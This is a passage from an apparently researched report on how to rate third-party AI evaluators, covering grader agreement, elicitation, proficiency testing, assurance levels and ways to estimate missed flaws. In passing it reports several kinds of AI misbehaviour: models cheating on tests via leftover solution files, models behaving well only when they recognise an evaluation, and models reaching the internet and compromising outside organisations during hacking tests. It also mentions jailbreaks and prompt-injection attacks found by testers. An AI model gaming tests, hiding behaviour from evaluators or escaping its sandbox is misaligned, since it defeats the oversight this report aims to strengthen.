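Kappa can be low even when two graders agree on most reports, if nearly all the reports get the same grade. Suppose both graders pass 46 of 50 reports, and each fails a different two of the remaining four. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce about the same agreement. The graders may be competent, but a sample with so few bad reports can't show whether they recognise one. The rater should therefore include some weak reports in the test and publish the raw counts next to kappa. For a scale with more than two grades, the rater can use Krippendorff's alpha, which can count a 0 against a 2 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2.

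By a common convention, agreement is "moderate" when kappa is above 0.41 and "substantial" when it is above 0.61. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that these labels come from behavioural science and have no special authority in AI evaluation. It proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores used in compliance decisions or regulatory reports. The exact number is a matter of judgement, but 0.40 is clearly too low for a public grade, since in the first example above, nearly one report in four would pass or fail depending on the grader.

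Graders should agree more easily on how much detail a report gives than on whether its argument works. Even to grade detail, Reuel and colleagues had two people separately score 390 items, and a lead author settled the disagreements.

Experts can disagree badly on harder questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a study in which three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error, and much of the disagreement came from the experts' different views of what an AI should do in such conversations. Clearer instructions can help when graders interpret "important unsupported step" differently, but they won't resolve a disagreement about how much evidence a safety claim needs. In that case, the rater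 should publish both views.

Graders who didn't write the rubric should take part in the test, because its writers already know what they meant by it. In their comparison, Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, settled disagreements in meetings and didn't report how often they had agreed beforehand. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also tried out their own rubric for AI systems, on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool. Both exercises were useful despite this limitation.

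### Evaluators who can't publish everything

A grade based only on public reports would penalise the evaluators with the deepest access, whose work readers are least able to check for themselves. An evaluator whose contract strictly limits what it can publish could reason very well and still score 0 for evidence, while one that tested a public product without a contract could publish everything and score 2.

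The best reply is to grade the full report confidentially. METR has done something similar with developers' own reports. It reviewed unredacted versions of the 2025 sabotage report mentioned earlier and of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

Private access can change a verdict. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 people in its staff survey believed the model met the danger threshold. From private correspondence, METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. Someone grading only the public text could not have spotted this. (METR counted it as a significant problem, then dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.)

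The rater could then publish a grade for the full reasoning and separately state how much of it the public can check. This protects evaluators who have good reasons for secrecy and still rewards those who publish more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights for the developer and editorial control for the evaluator. It argues that outsiders can't assess the evidence from a short summary, although detailed reports take more work and are more likely to expose vulnerabilities.

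Partial disclosure can also be very useful. AAIMES Network suggests that an evaluator with a dangerous set of test questions should keep the questions private but explain how it created and checked them, perhaps with harmless invented examples. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details if an independent third party sees them and vouches for them publicly.

Confidential grading has its own drawbacks. The public has to trust the rater instead of the evaluator, and a watchdog without legal powers needs the developer's permission to see the full report. The evaluator may also be reluctant to dispute redactions with a company whose cooperation it needs. In a comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a reader quotes METR as having applied a "relatively high bar" before pushing back on redactions. A rater who reads both the full and redacted versions can at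 least tell the public if a redaction hides something that matters to the conclusion.

A developer's veto over publication is harder to deal with, because the rater never sees the reports the developer blocks. Those reports may be the most critical ones, even if every published report is excellent. The rater should ask each evaluator for a list of all its assessments, including unpublished ones, and say publicly if a contract prevents the evaluator from providing the list.

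### Good writing and full checklists

A well-written report can also hide weak work. Staufer and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues both stress that they score the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1, and disclosed that it had used a version with a single correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's disclosure was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

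Grading a report against a rubric can't establish whether the tests were sound. That takes a separate check of the evaluator's methods. But a grader can make it harder for a report to score well on good prose alone. The grader can give a second grader the evidence without the conclusion and ask what it supports. If the second grader reaches a much weaker conclusion, the report was probably convincing partly because of its writing. The first grader can also pick a few important sentences and ask the evaluator for the records behind them.

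A checklist has a similar weakness, because an evaluator can fill in every item and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. METR's review of a developer's argument gives an example. METR had no remaining complaint about how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, but found significant problems with the reasoning. In Anthropic's staff survey, the lowest risk that respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if sixteen people all chose that answer and Anthropic described the survey perfectly, the result wouldn't show that the risk was very low.

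Adding up points makes the problem worse, since a report with a broken argument could still score 14 out of 16. The rater should therefore fail any report that fails the "steps" item because its conclusion doesn't follow, whatever it scores elsewhere. METR similarly sorts problems by whether they would change the main conclusion. Graders should also have to write a short paragraph naming the weakest step and explaining whether the conclusion holds without it. Evaluators will learn to write for any rubric, but they will find it harder to prepare for a grader who has to find the weakest point in their particular argument.

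## How can the thoroughness of an evaluator's methods be checked?

An evaluator can reason well and report honestly about tests that were too short, measured the wrong ability or ran on the wrong version of the model. A rater therefore has to examine the work behind the report to catch these flaws.

In July 2026, the government testing bodies of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network) finished *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. They built on AI 800-2, a draft from the American standards agency, NIST. NIST asked for comments on the draft by the end of March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guide covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers to a set of tasks. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people do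 harm, and its advice only partly fits AI agents. Frontier evaluators do a lot of all three kinds of work, so a rater can use the guide's principles but will need other sources for some standards.

### What thorough work consists of

A thorough evaluator makes sure the test measures what it is supposed to, a property called validity. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to define the ability being tested, then inspect a candidate test's questions and record how they relate to it. Even a relevant test can be useless if nearly every strong model gets top marks, or if the model learned the answers in training. Average accuracy can also hide erratic behaviour, and a Princeton University response to NIST's draft argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well.

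The evaluator also has to bring out what the model can really do, a process called elicitation. A low score may only be due to poor prompts. But if an evaluator keeps adjusting its prompts on the same tasks it uses for the reported score, that score will partly reflect prompts that happen to suit those tasks. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final run.

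Deciding how much effort is enough is harder. One sensible piece of evidence is a graph of the model's success against the computing budget, which should be flat by the point where the evaluator stopped. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on two models doing hacking tasks. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) produced almost no extra successes, though more capable models might well have benefited from the increase.

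Coverage matters because a model can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injection attacks, which insert instructions meant to override a model's rules, worked against one model 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. An evaluator who tested only in English would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability to these attacks.

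Thorough evaluators run each task several times, because models don't behave the same way every time. In the hacking tests, two models each tried 79 of the easier tasks ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the tasks, and the other did so for 39. If a model can do something dangerous one time in five, a single attempt will miss that ability 80% of the time, while ten attempts will miss it only about 11% of the time.

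Software that grades answers needs checking too, especially when the "judge" is an AI model. In the Japanese part of the multilingual exercise, human reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of safety questions unacceptable. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 90% of all the answers, though the true agreement may have been lower because they could see its verdicts. But it caught only 41 of the 81 unacceptable answers, so a rater should ask how many bad answers the judge missed.

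Finally, the evaluator has to confirm that it tested the system people use. A hosting company may serve a compressed version of a model, or a bug may make the model perform worse than it should. The network suggests comparing early results with published scores and investigating large gaps. Even then, the developer may have supplied a different model from the one it sells. To detect this, Brundage and colleagues propose a statistical signature of the tested model, which the evaluator can compare with the public one.

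Few small evaluators can afford all of this. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice to identify which results would change a decision, start with light tests, and test further where those find something. The AAIMES Network considers it an open question which steps a poorly funded evaluator should prioritise. But a rater shouldn't weight every step equally, because running too few trials makes a result less certain, while testing the wrong model can make the whole result worthless.

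### Reading the files and repeating the work

The easiest check is to read the evaluator's working files. The network advises evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received and produced and how the judge graded it, along with the model version, the settings and the purpose of each run. A rater can use these records to check whether the evaluator tuned its prompts on the final tasks and whether the model cheated, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment.

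Reading can also turn up plain mistakes. In their analysis of the hacking tests, Seah and colleagues found that the model they call E did worse as the temperature (a setting for randomness) went up, while Model F hardly changed. Their list of key findings has the two models the other way round. A careful reader would notice the contradiction and could use the logs to check which version is correct.

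But the files only show what the evaluator did. If a model failed a task ten times, a reader can't easily tell whether a better prompt would have worked.

A better check is re-performance, in which a second evaluator gets the same access and repeats the assessment. Rerunning the first evaluator's code can reveal mistakes in how the tests were carried out, but it repeats any flaw in their design. Designing new tests from the original question can expose a bad design, though the two evaluators may then disagree about whose method was better. Most raters will probably start with the rerun because it is cheaper.

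A rater can repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tasks, chosen after the evaluator has handed in its results. If the evaluator botched one task in ten, a random sample of 20 will include at least one botched task about 88% of the time. However, the developer has to grant access again and may have withdrawn the version that the evaluator tested. The results also won't match exactly, because a model's answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, so the rater has to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

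### Giving several evaluators the same model

Laboratories have a standard way to decide this. In proficiency testing, an organiser gives many laboratories the same material to measure and compares their answers. Eurachem's *How can proficiency testing help my laboratory?*, a leaflet from a European network of chemistry laboratories, gives the usual score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and σ is the standard deviation the organiser uses to judge performance. Eurachem follows the cut-offs in the international standard ISO 13528. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. In either direction, a score beyond 2 but below 3 is a warning, and a score of 3 or more is unsatisfactory.

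Suppose several evaluators measure what share of hacking tasks a model can complete. The reference pass rate is 40%, σ is 5 points, and one evaluator reports 27%. That evaluator's score is (27 − 40) / 5 = −2.6, which counts as a warning. The most likely explanation is weak elicitation, meaning the evaluator got less out of the model than it should have. A score of +2.6 would suggest other problems, such as a model that cheated without the evaluator noticing.

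One warning isn't enough to mark an evaluator down. If results follow a normal distribution, a competent evaluator will score outside the satisfactory range about one time in 20. Scoring below −2 twice in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,900 pairs of tests, so a rater should look for repeated low scores.

The score depends heavily on the choice of σ. If each evaluator ran its own random sample of 100 tasks once, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, close to the 5 used in the example. With 30 tasks it would be about 8.9 points, and the same 27% would score only −1.5.

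Frontier AI has few evaluators, so the rater should fix σ in advance. If X is instead the group's own average and σ its own standard deviation, the largest score anyone in a group of n can get is (n − 1)/√n. That is about 1.15 for three evaluators and 1.79 for five, so nobody in a group of five could trigger a warning, however bad their work.

Evaluators can also agree on a wrong result. Five evaluators might use the same clumsy prompt and all get 40%, while a sixth writes a better one and gets 60%. Against a reference of 40%, the sixth scores +4 and fails, although only it measured the model's ability properly. A rater can reduce this risk by checking why an outlier differs before penalising it, and by inviting evaluators who use different methods. A test system with planted flaws avoids the problem, because the rater already knows what evaluators should find.

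### What the joint testing exercises found

The AAIMES Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published three joint testing exercises. Its members ran them to improve their methods, not to grade each other, but the results give some idea of how much competent teams can differ.

In the first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how much text they let the model write. After these problems were fixed, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

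On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 when the American team ran it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 73.3 when Britain did. Nobody had made a mistake this time. The teams had chosen different prompts to see how much the choice mattered, and the Americans had let the model reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions. If a rater had measured how many standard deviations each score was from the three teams' average, all three results would have fallen between about −1 and +1, despite a gap of more than nine points between the highest and lowest scores.

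The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, in which members coordinated more closely. Singapore tested two models in ten languages, and members reviewed the answers in languages they knew. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. Britain ran the cybersecurity tests with prompts the members had agreed on beforehand. The disagreements that Vij and colleagues measured were mostly between human reviewers and the automated judge, and reached 18.9% of answers in Japanese. Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning.

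The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore tested two of them for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Its two judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two other models. They started from a common set-up, and then each varied different settings.

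Agreeing on a set-up made the later exercises faster and easier to interpret, but less useful for comparing evaluators. Three evaluators using the same faulty set-up could agree closely on a score that was too low. In the hacking tests, faults in the test computers, such as missing files, turned up in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

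### What access rules out

An evaluator may miss a flaw because it had limited access, even if it is skilled. If it can only send questions to a model, it can't check how the developer trained the model or whether staff followed the release policy. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an assessment can support.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
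|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some private documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, company records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
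| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Access and time only set an upper limit on the assurance an evaluation can provide. An evaluator that has six months of access to internal records but barely reads them hasn't earned AAL-2.

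### Should a rater grade the work or the assurance?

Suppose a system has ten serious flaws, four of which an evaluator could find from outside. Evaluator A has only outside access and finds three of the four. Evaluator B has internal access, could have found all ten, and finds five. A did better work with the access it had, but it missed seven flaws to B's five. A developer choosing whom to give internal access next year would probably do better with A, though someone deciding whether to trust this system would learn more from B.

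If the rater graded only the assurance achieved, an evaluator's grade would depend heavily on how much access developers gave it. Evaluators would then have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and newcomers would struggle to get a good grade. Grading only the work done given the access might lead readers to trust a highly rated evaluator's two-week test far more than they should.

The PAAI framework helps with the related problem of working out what an evaluator was responsible for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking at four things: power (who decides what to test, and who controls the computers, data and money), access (the terms on which it is given), adequacy (whether the arrangements are good enough for the purpose) and independence (whether the evaluator can choose, run, publish and repeat its tests without someone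 else's approval). AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single assessment, whereas PAAI is for judging whether an evaluator could have obtained those conditions.

They applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to the three joint exercises. In the exercise on agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran and scored them. A rater could fairly grade Kenya on the quality of its tasks, but shouldn't mark it down because Singapore ran each task only once. Canada, a much richer country, also has no record of running the models in any of the three exercises, so money doesn't fully explain who got to run them.

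In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the resources were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They also worked mainly from published documents, which can't show whether an institute chose a limited role or had to accept one. They deliberately avoided numerical scores, and a rater using the framework should probably do the same, because it is better suited to explaining a grade than to calculating one.

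A rater should therefore report the two judgements separately, because merging them into one number would hide the difference between A and B. The grade for work describes the evaluator and builds up over many assessments. The assurance level applies to a single assessment and should appear beside its conclusion.

Evaluators have some say in how much access they get, so limited access shouldn't excuse every gap in their work. They can ask for more, turn down a job, or tell readers what they couldn't examine. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. An evaluator that accepts such a refusal and still issues a clean report has done poor work, even if it ran every permitted test perfectly.

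An evaluator could earn an excellent grade by taking only small, simple jobs. The rater should publish the assurance levels at which the evaluator earned its grade, because skill at testing a model from outside is little evidence that a team can interpret a company's internal records.

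## How can a record of finding material deficiencies be measured?

Careful methods are worth paying for only if they catch flaws, so a rater will also want to know which flaws each evaluator has caught and missed. Misses are harder to count because most are still unknown.

### What counts as material?

Financial auditors also call an error material if it could change a reasonable decision, but they usually set a monetary threshold before they start, often around 5% of profit before tax. They then apply judgement, because even an error below the threshold matters if it hides a fraud. The threshold helps two auditors agree on whether the same error is material, although the figure isn't scientific.

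AI evaluators have no such figure, because there is no common unit for measuring flaws in AI systems. The draft Great American AI Act quantifies catastrophic harm, for example as $1 billion of damage, but an evaluator who finds a way around a safeguard would still have to guess how likely it was to cause harm on that scale. Brundage and colleagues want audits at their highest assurance level to rule out "materially significant deception" by the developer, but the size of a deception is no easier to measure.

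A very low threshold for materiality would make the record useless. The AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If all of those counted as material, every system would be deficient and any patient evaluator could claim a perfect record. But the Institute also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, at least for some kinds of malicious request. A rater could therefore define materiality for safeguards partly by effort, so that a method an expert can find in a day counts and one that takes a team several months may not.

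A flaw's severity can also depend on what an attacker combines it with. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A rater who stopped at the first analysis would have recorded no material findings, while one who later counted each flaw separately would have recorded two, even though both flaws were part of the same attack.

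A small panel can judge whether each finding is material by applying a threshold written in advance for each kind of work, without knowing which evaluator reported the finding. If a developer made a false claim, for instance, the panel could ask whether a customer who knew the truth would have had good reason to buy something else. This is better than counting a flaw as material if the developer fixed it, because developers fix trivial flaws when it's easy to do so and sometimes leave serious ones unfixed.

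### Flaws that developers fixed

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the institute attacked them again, and they repeated this process through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, and others to changes in how the company enforced its policies or trained the software that screens conversations.

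British and American government testers also found weaknesses in Anthropic's screening software, both before and after the company released models such as Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They examined several versions of the software before release. One weakness led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching only that flaw.

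In a case from April 2026, the UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed this. The institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration issue, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also mentions. The institute deserves credit for the finding whether or not the fix worked, but a rater can't assume the flaw is gone. If somebody later gets past the final safeguards, the rater shouldn't count that as a miss by testers who couldn't test them.

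So outside testers can find flaws serious enough for a developer to act on, but the two accounts from 2025 don't establish how often they do. Developers wrote both accounts about partnerships they were pleased with, and neither company lists anything its testers missed.

### Why counting findings misleads

The simplest measure of an evaluator's record is the number of material deficiencies it has found. To see what is wrong with it, assume that each client has either one material deficiency or none. Then:

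expected findings = engagements × share of clients with a deficiency × detection rate

A mediocre evaluator with 20 clients, 40% of them deficient, and a detection rate of 50% can expect to find 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4 deficiencies. An excellent evaluator with 20 clients, 10% of them deficient, and a detection rate of 90% can expect to find 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. The mediocre evaluator would rank well above the excellent one by number of findings, even though it would miss about four deficiencies and the excellent one would probably miss none.

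Dividing by the number of engagements doesn't solve this, because the mediocre evaluator would still have a finding in 20% of its engagements, against 9% for the excellent one. It does correct for how much work each evaluator gets, which the evaluator often can't control. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Losing that work would reduce the institute's count of findings, however good its staff were.

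The detection rate depends partly on the developer, who decides how long the evaluator has. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 but only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following February. Some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said they now had days instead of weeks. Researchers also often have to share one connection to the model with other testers, and soon hit its usage limits.

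### Adjusting for the mix of clients

A fairer measure compares the material deficiencies an evaluator found with those a typical evaluator would have found at the same clients. Statisticians do something similar when they compare death rates at hospitals whose patients differ in age and illness.

Say that, across all evaluators, 30% of assessments of major new models turn up a material deficiency, and 5% of assessments of minor updates do. One evaluator has assessed 15 major models and five updates. A typical evaluator would have found 15 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 4.75 deficiencies, and this one found four, or 84% of the expected number. Its rival has assessed five major models and 15 updates, for which the expected number is 2.25, and found three, or 133%. The rival found fewer deficiencies but did better given its clients. (With so few findings, the difference could easily be luck.)

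The rater should also adjust for access. In its work with OpenAI, the UK institute could read the reasoning of the software that monitored conversations, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These privileges helped it find failures that ordinary attackers would have struggled to reach, so it would be unfair to compare its findings directly with those of an evaluator who had neither.

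Adjustment works only for client differences that the rater can observe. Developers that take safety seriously may tend to hire strict evaluators, and their models may have fewer flaws than other models of the same type. A strict evaluator would then find fewer deficiencies than the formula predicts and get a low score for having careful clients. Adding more client characteristics to the formula helps a little, but the whole field has only a few dozen assessments, so the rater would soon have more categories than findings.

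The benchmark is also only an average. If every evaluator is bad at testing AI agents, one that finds as few flaws in agents as the others will score 100%. And an evaluator that does nearly all the work on one type of system will mostly be compared with its own results.

### Do findings depend on who inspects?

Comparing different inspectors at the same client avoids many of these problems, and research on factories comes close to doing so. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for a standard set of violations, such as child labour and blocked exits. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different teams' audits of the same factory, while allowing for the year and the number of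 previous audits.

Auditors reported 6.5 violations on average. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer. All-female teams reported 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses in audit skills reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees had no clear effect. When the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations.

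The firm didn't assign its teams at random, though its managers said they chose them mainly by language and availability. Short and colleagues also had no independent count of the violations at each factory, so they could see that some teams reported more violations than others but had to infer that those teams missed fewer.

These differences are fairly small, which somewhat weakens the case for rating evaluators at all. But the auditors shared an employer and a checklist, and comparing groups of them hides much of the variation between individuals. AI evaluators share neither, so they probably differ more, though that is a guess. Direct evidence on what auditors catch is scarce in other fields too. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out who should audit advanced AI, but did not directly measure the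 audits' effectiveness.

The same inspector can be stricter at some times than at others. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. It compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so it shows how an inspector's circumstances affect the number of violations cited, but not which inspectors were better. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, which would add up to about 12% fewer on the fifth visit than on the first. They cited about 5% fewer if the visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, and 1.5% more for each violation they had cited at the previous establishment.

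*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of the previous inspection. An AI evaluator that takes on twice as many jobs with the same staff may similarly detect a smaller share of deficiencies. A rater should therefore check an evaluator's workload before assuming that its detection rate from a quiet year still holds.

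### Why a good evaluator's record can look empty

In the factory study, auditors found fewer violations each time they returned to a factory. Compared with the first audit, they found about 0.9 fewer at the second, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. This is most likely because factories fixed the violations, though some may have learned to hide them.

AI developers can do the same, and a strict evaluator may lead them to start before it arrives. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% detection rate and 20 clients, 40% of which would normally have a material deficiency. If the clients didn't prepare, it would find about seven. But because they expect it to catch deficiencies, they test their models harder beforehand, and only 5% are still deficient when it begins work, so it finds about one. A careless evaluator with a 30% detection rate and 20 clients that haven't prepared would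 find two or three. That is more than the strict evaluator finds, even though the strict evaluator led seven of its clients to fix their deficiencies before it began work.

Something like this may have happened in the UK institute's project with OpenAI. The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger over the months of joint work. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that got past all of them, and developing that attack set off many of OpenAI's alarms. A rater who counted findings per week might have lowered the institute's rating while its work was succeeding.

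A falling count of deficiencies can also mean that the evaluator has become complacent, as the result for returning factory auditors suggests. The rater can check by sending a different evaluator to the same client. If the newcomer also finds little, the client has probably improved. The rater can also ask developers what they changed after learning who would test them, or give the evaluator a system with known defects that no developer has had a chance to clean up.

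### How misses come to light

To calculate a detection rate, the rater has to know what the evaluator missed as well as what it found. Sometimes a disaster reveals a miss. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions, and weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there. Short and colleagues recount that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of them inside.

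In other cases, someone else finds the flaw later. In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that can search a user's email as well as the web. Researchers at the security firm Radware later found that hackers could have used it to extract Gmail data, and OpenAI had patched the flaw by September, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). An evaluator who had judged the tool secure at launch could have kept a clean record for months.

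A miss can last much longer if it comes from what the evaluator chose to measure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that NIST regularly tests face recognition software but didn't measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. NIST therefore overlooked for years that such software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The problem drew attention only after an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, carried out an audit.

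Whistleblowers can reveal flaws that the developer already knew about. Raji and colleagues mention reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. If a developer hid such evidence from an evaluator, the rater should record a miss only if the evaluator could have found the problem with the access it had, or if it failed to tell readers what it couldn't see.

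Incidents can also expose mistakes in an evaluator's own work. In the summer of 2026, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during hacking tests with Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving the evaluator. In a separate incident in July, the UK institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during its tests of OpenAI models, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. A rater should count both cases under the thoroughness of the evaluator's methods, because neither is a missed deficiency in a client's system.

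Missed flaws become public slowly, which makes newer evaluators look better than they are. If half of all missed flaws become public within a year and 80% within three years, an evaluator that missed ten flaws three years ago will have eight known misses, while one that missed ten flaws one year ago will have five. The rater should compare evaluators over the same period after each report, such as the first 12 months, and revise older grades as more misses emerge. Evaluators of obscure systems will also appear to miss less, because fewer people look for flaws in those systems.

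Before recording a miss, the rater has to confirm that the flaw was in the version the evaluator tested and within the scope of the job. The Gmail flaw, for example, would not count against an evaluator who had tested only the underlying model's knowledge of biology.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A rater can have two evaluators examine the same system separately and see how far their findings overlap, rather than wait for missed deficiencies to surface. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

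Suppose Evaluator C finds 12 material flaws and Evaluator D finds ten, with six flaws on both lists. C found six of D's ten, so its detection rate is about 60%. D found six of C's 12, so its rate is about 50%. The estimated number of flaws in the system is:

total = (C's findings × D's findings) / shared findings = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

C and D found 16 different flaws between them, which leaves about four that neither found. This estimate is rough, because the total would rise from 20 to 24 if both had found five of the same flaws instead of six.

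The calculation assumes that D is no more likely to find a flaw that C found than one that C missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the system really has 40 flaws, but 20 of them appear only in languages that neither evaluator tested, C and D could produce exactly the same lists as before. The rater would still calculate detection rates of 60% and 50%, even though the true rates are 30% and 25%.

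The models themselves can create a blind spot like this. Axios reports that they increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every evaluator with recognisable tests will miss the same bad behaviour. The evaluators' lists could then overlap heavily, making them all look more thorough than they were.

Estimated detection rates are also too high if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose each evaluator has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 30. Each evaluator would find about 12 flaws, and about eight would be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The rater would estimate that the system has about 17 flaws and that each evaluator finds 70% of them, when it actually has 40 and each evaluator finds 30%.

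Specialisation pushes the estimate the other way. A biology team and a hacking team might have no findings in common, even if both are excellent, and the formula would then require dividing by zero. The rater should compare only findings within the scope both evaluators covered. Within that scope, it's safest to treat the estimated total as a minimum and the detection rates as maximums, because the evaluators may share blind spots. Choosing evaluators with different methods makes shared blind spots less likely but can't rule them out.

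A rater can tell which of two evaluators did better on the same system without knowing how many flaws the system has. If evaluator C found 12 flaws and evaluator D found 10, C's detection rate was 1.2 times D's, whether the system had 20 flaws or 40.

The method's main drawback is the cost of two full assessments of the same system. Some of the evidence may already exist, because the British and American institutes have both tested Anthropic's safeguards. But Anthropic credits the weaknesses to government testers as a group, so outsiders can't tell which ones both institutes found. A rater could ask for each institute's list of weaknesses.

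### False alarms

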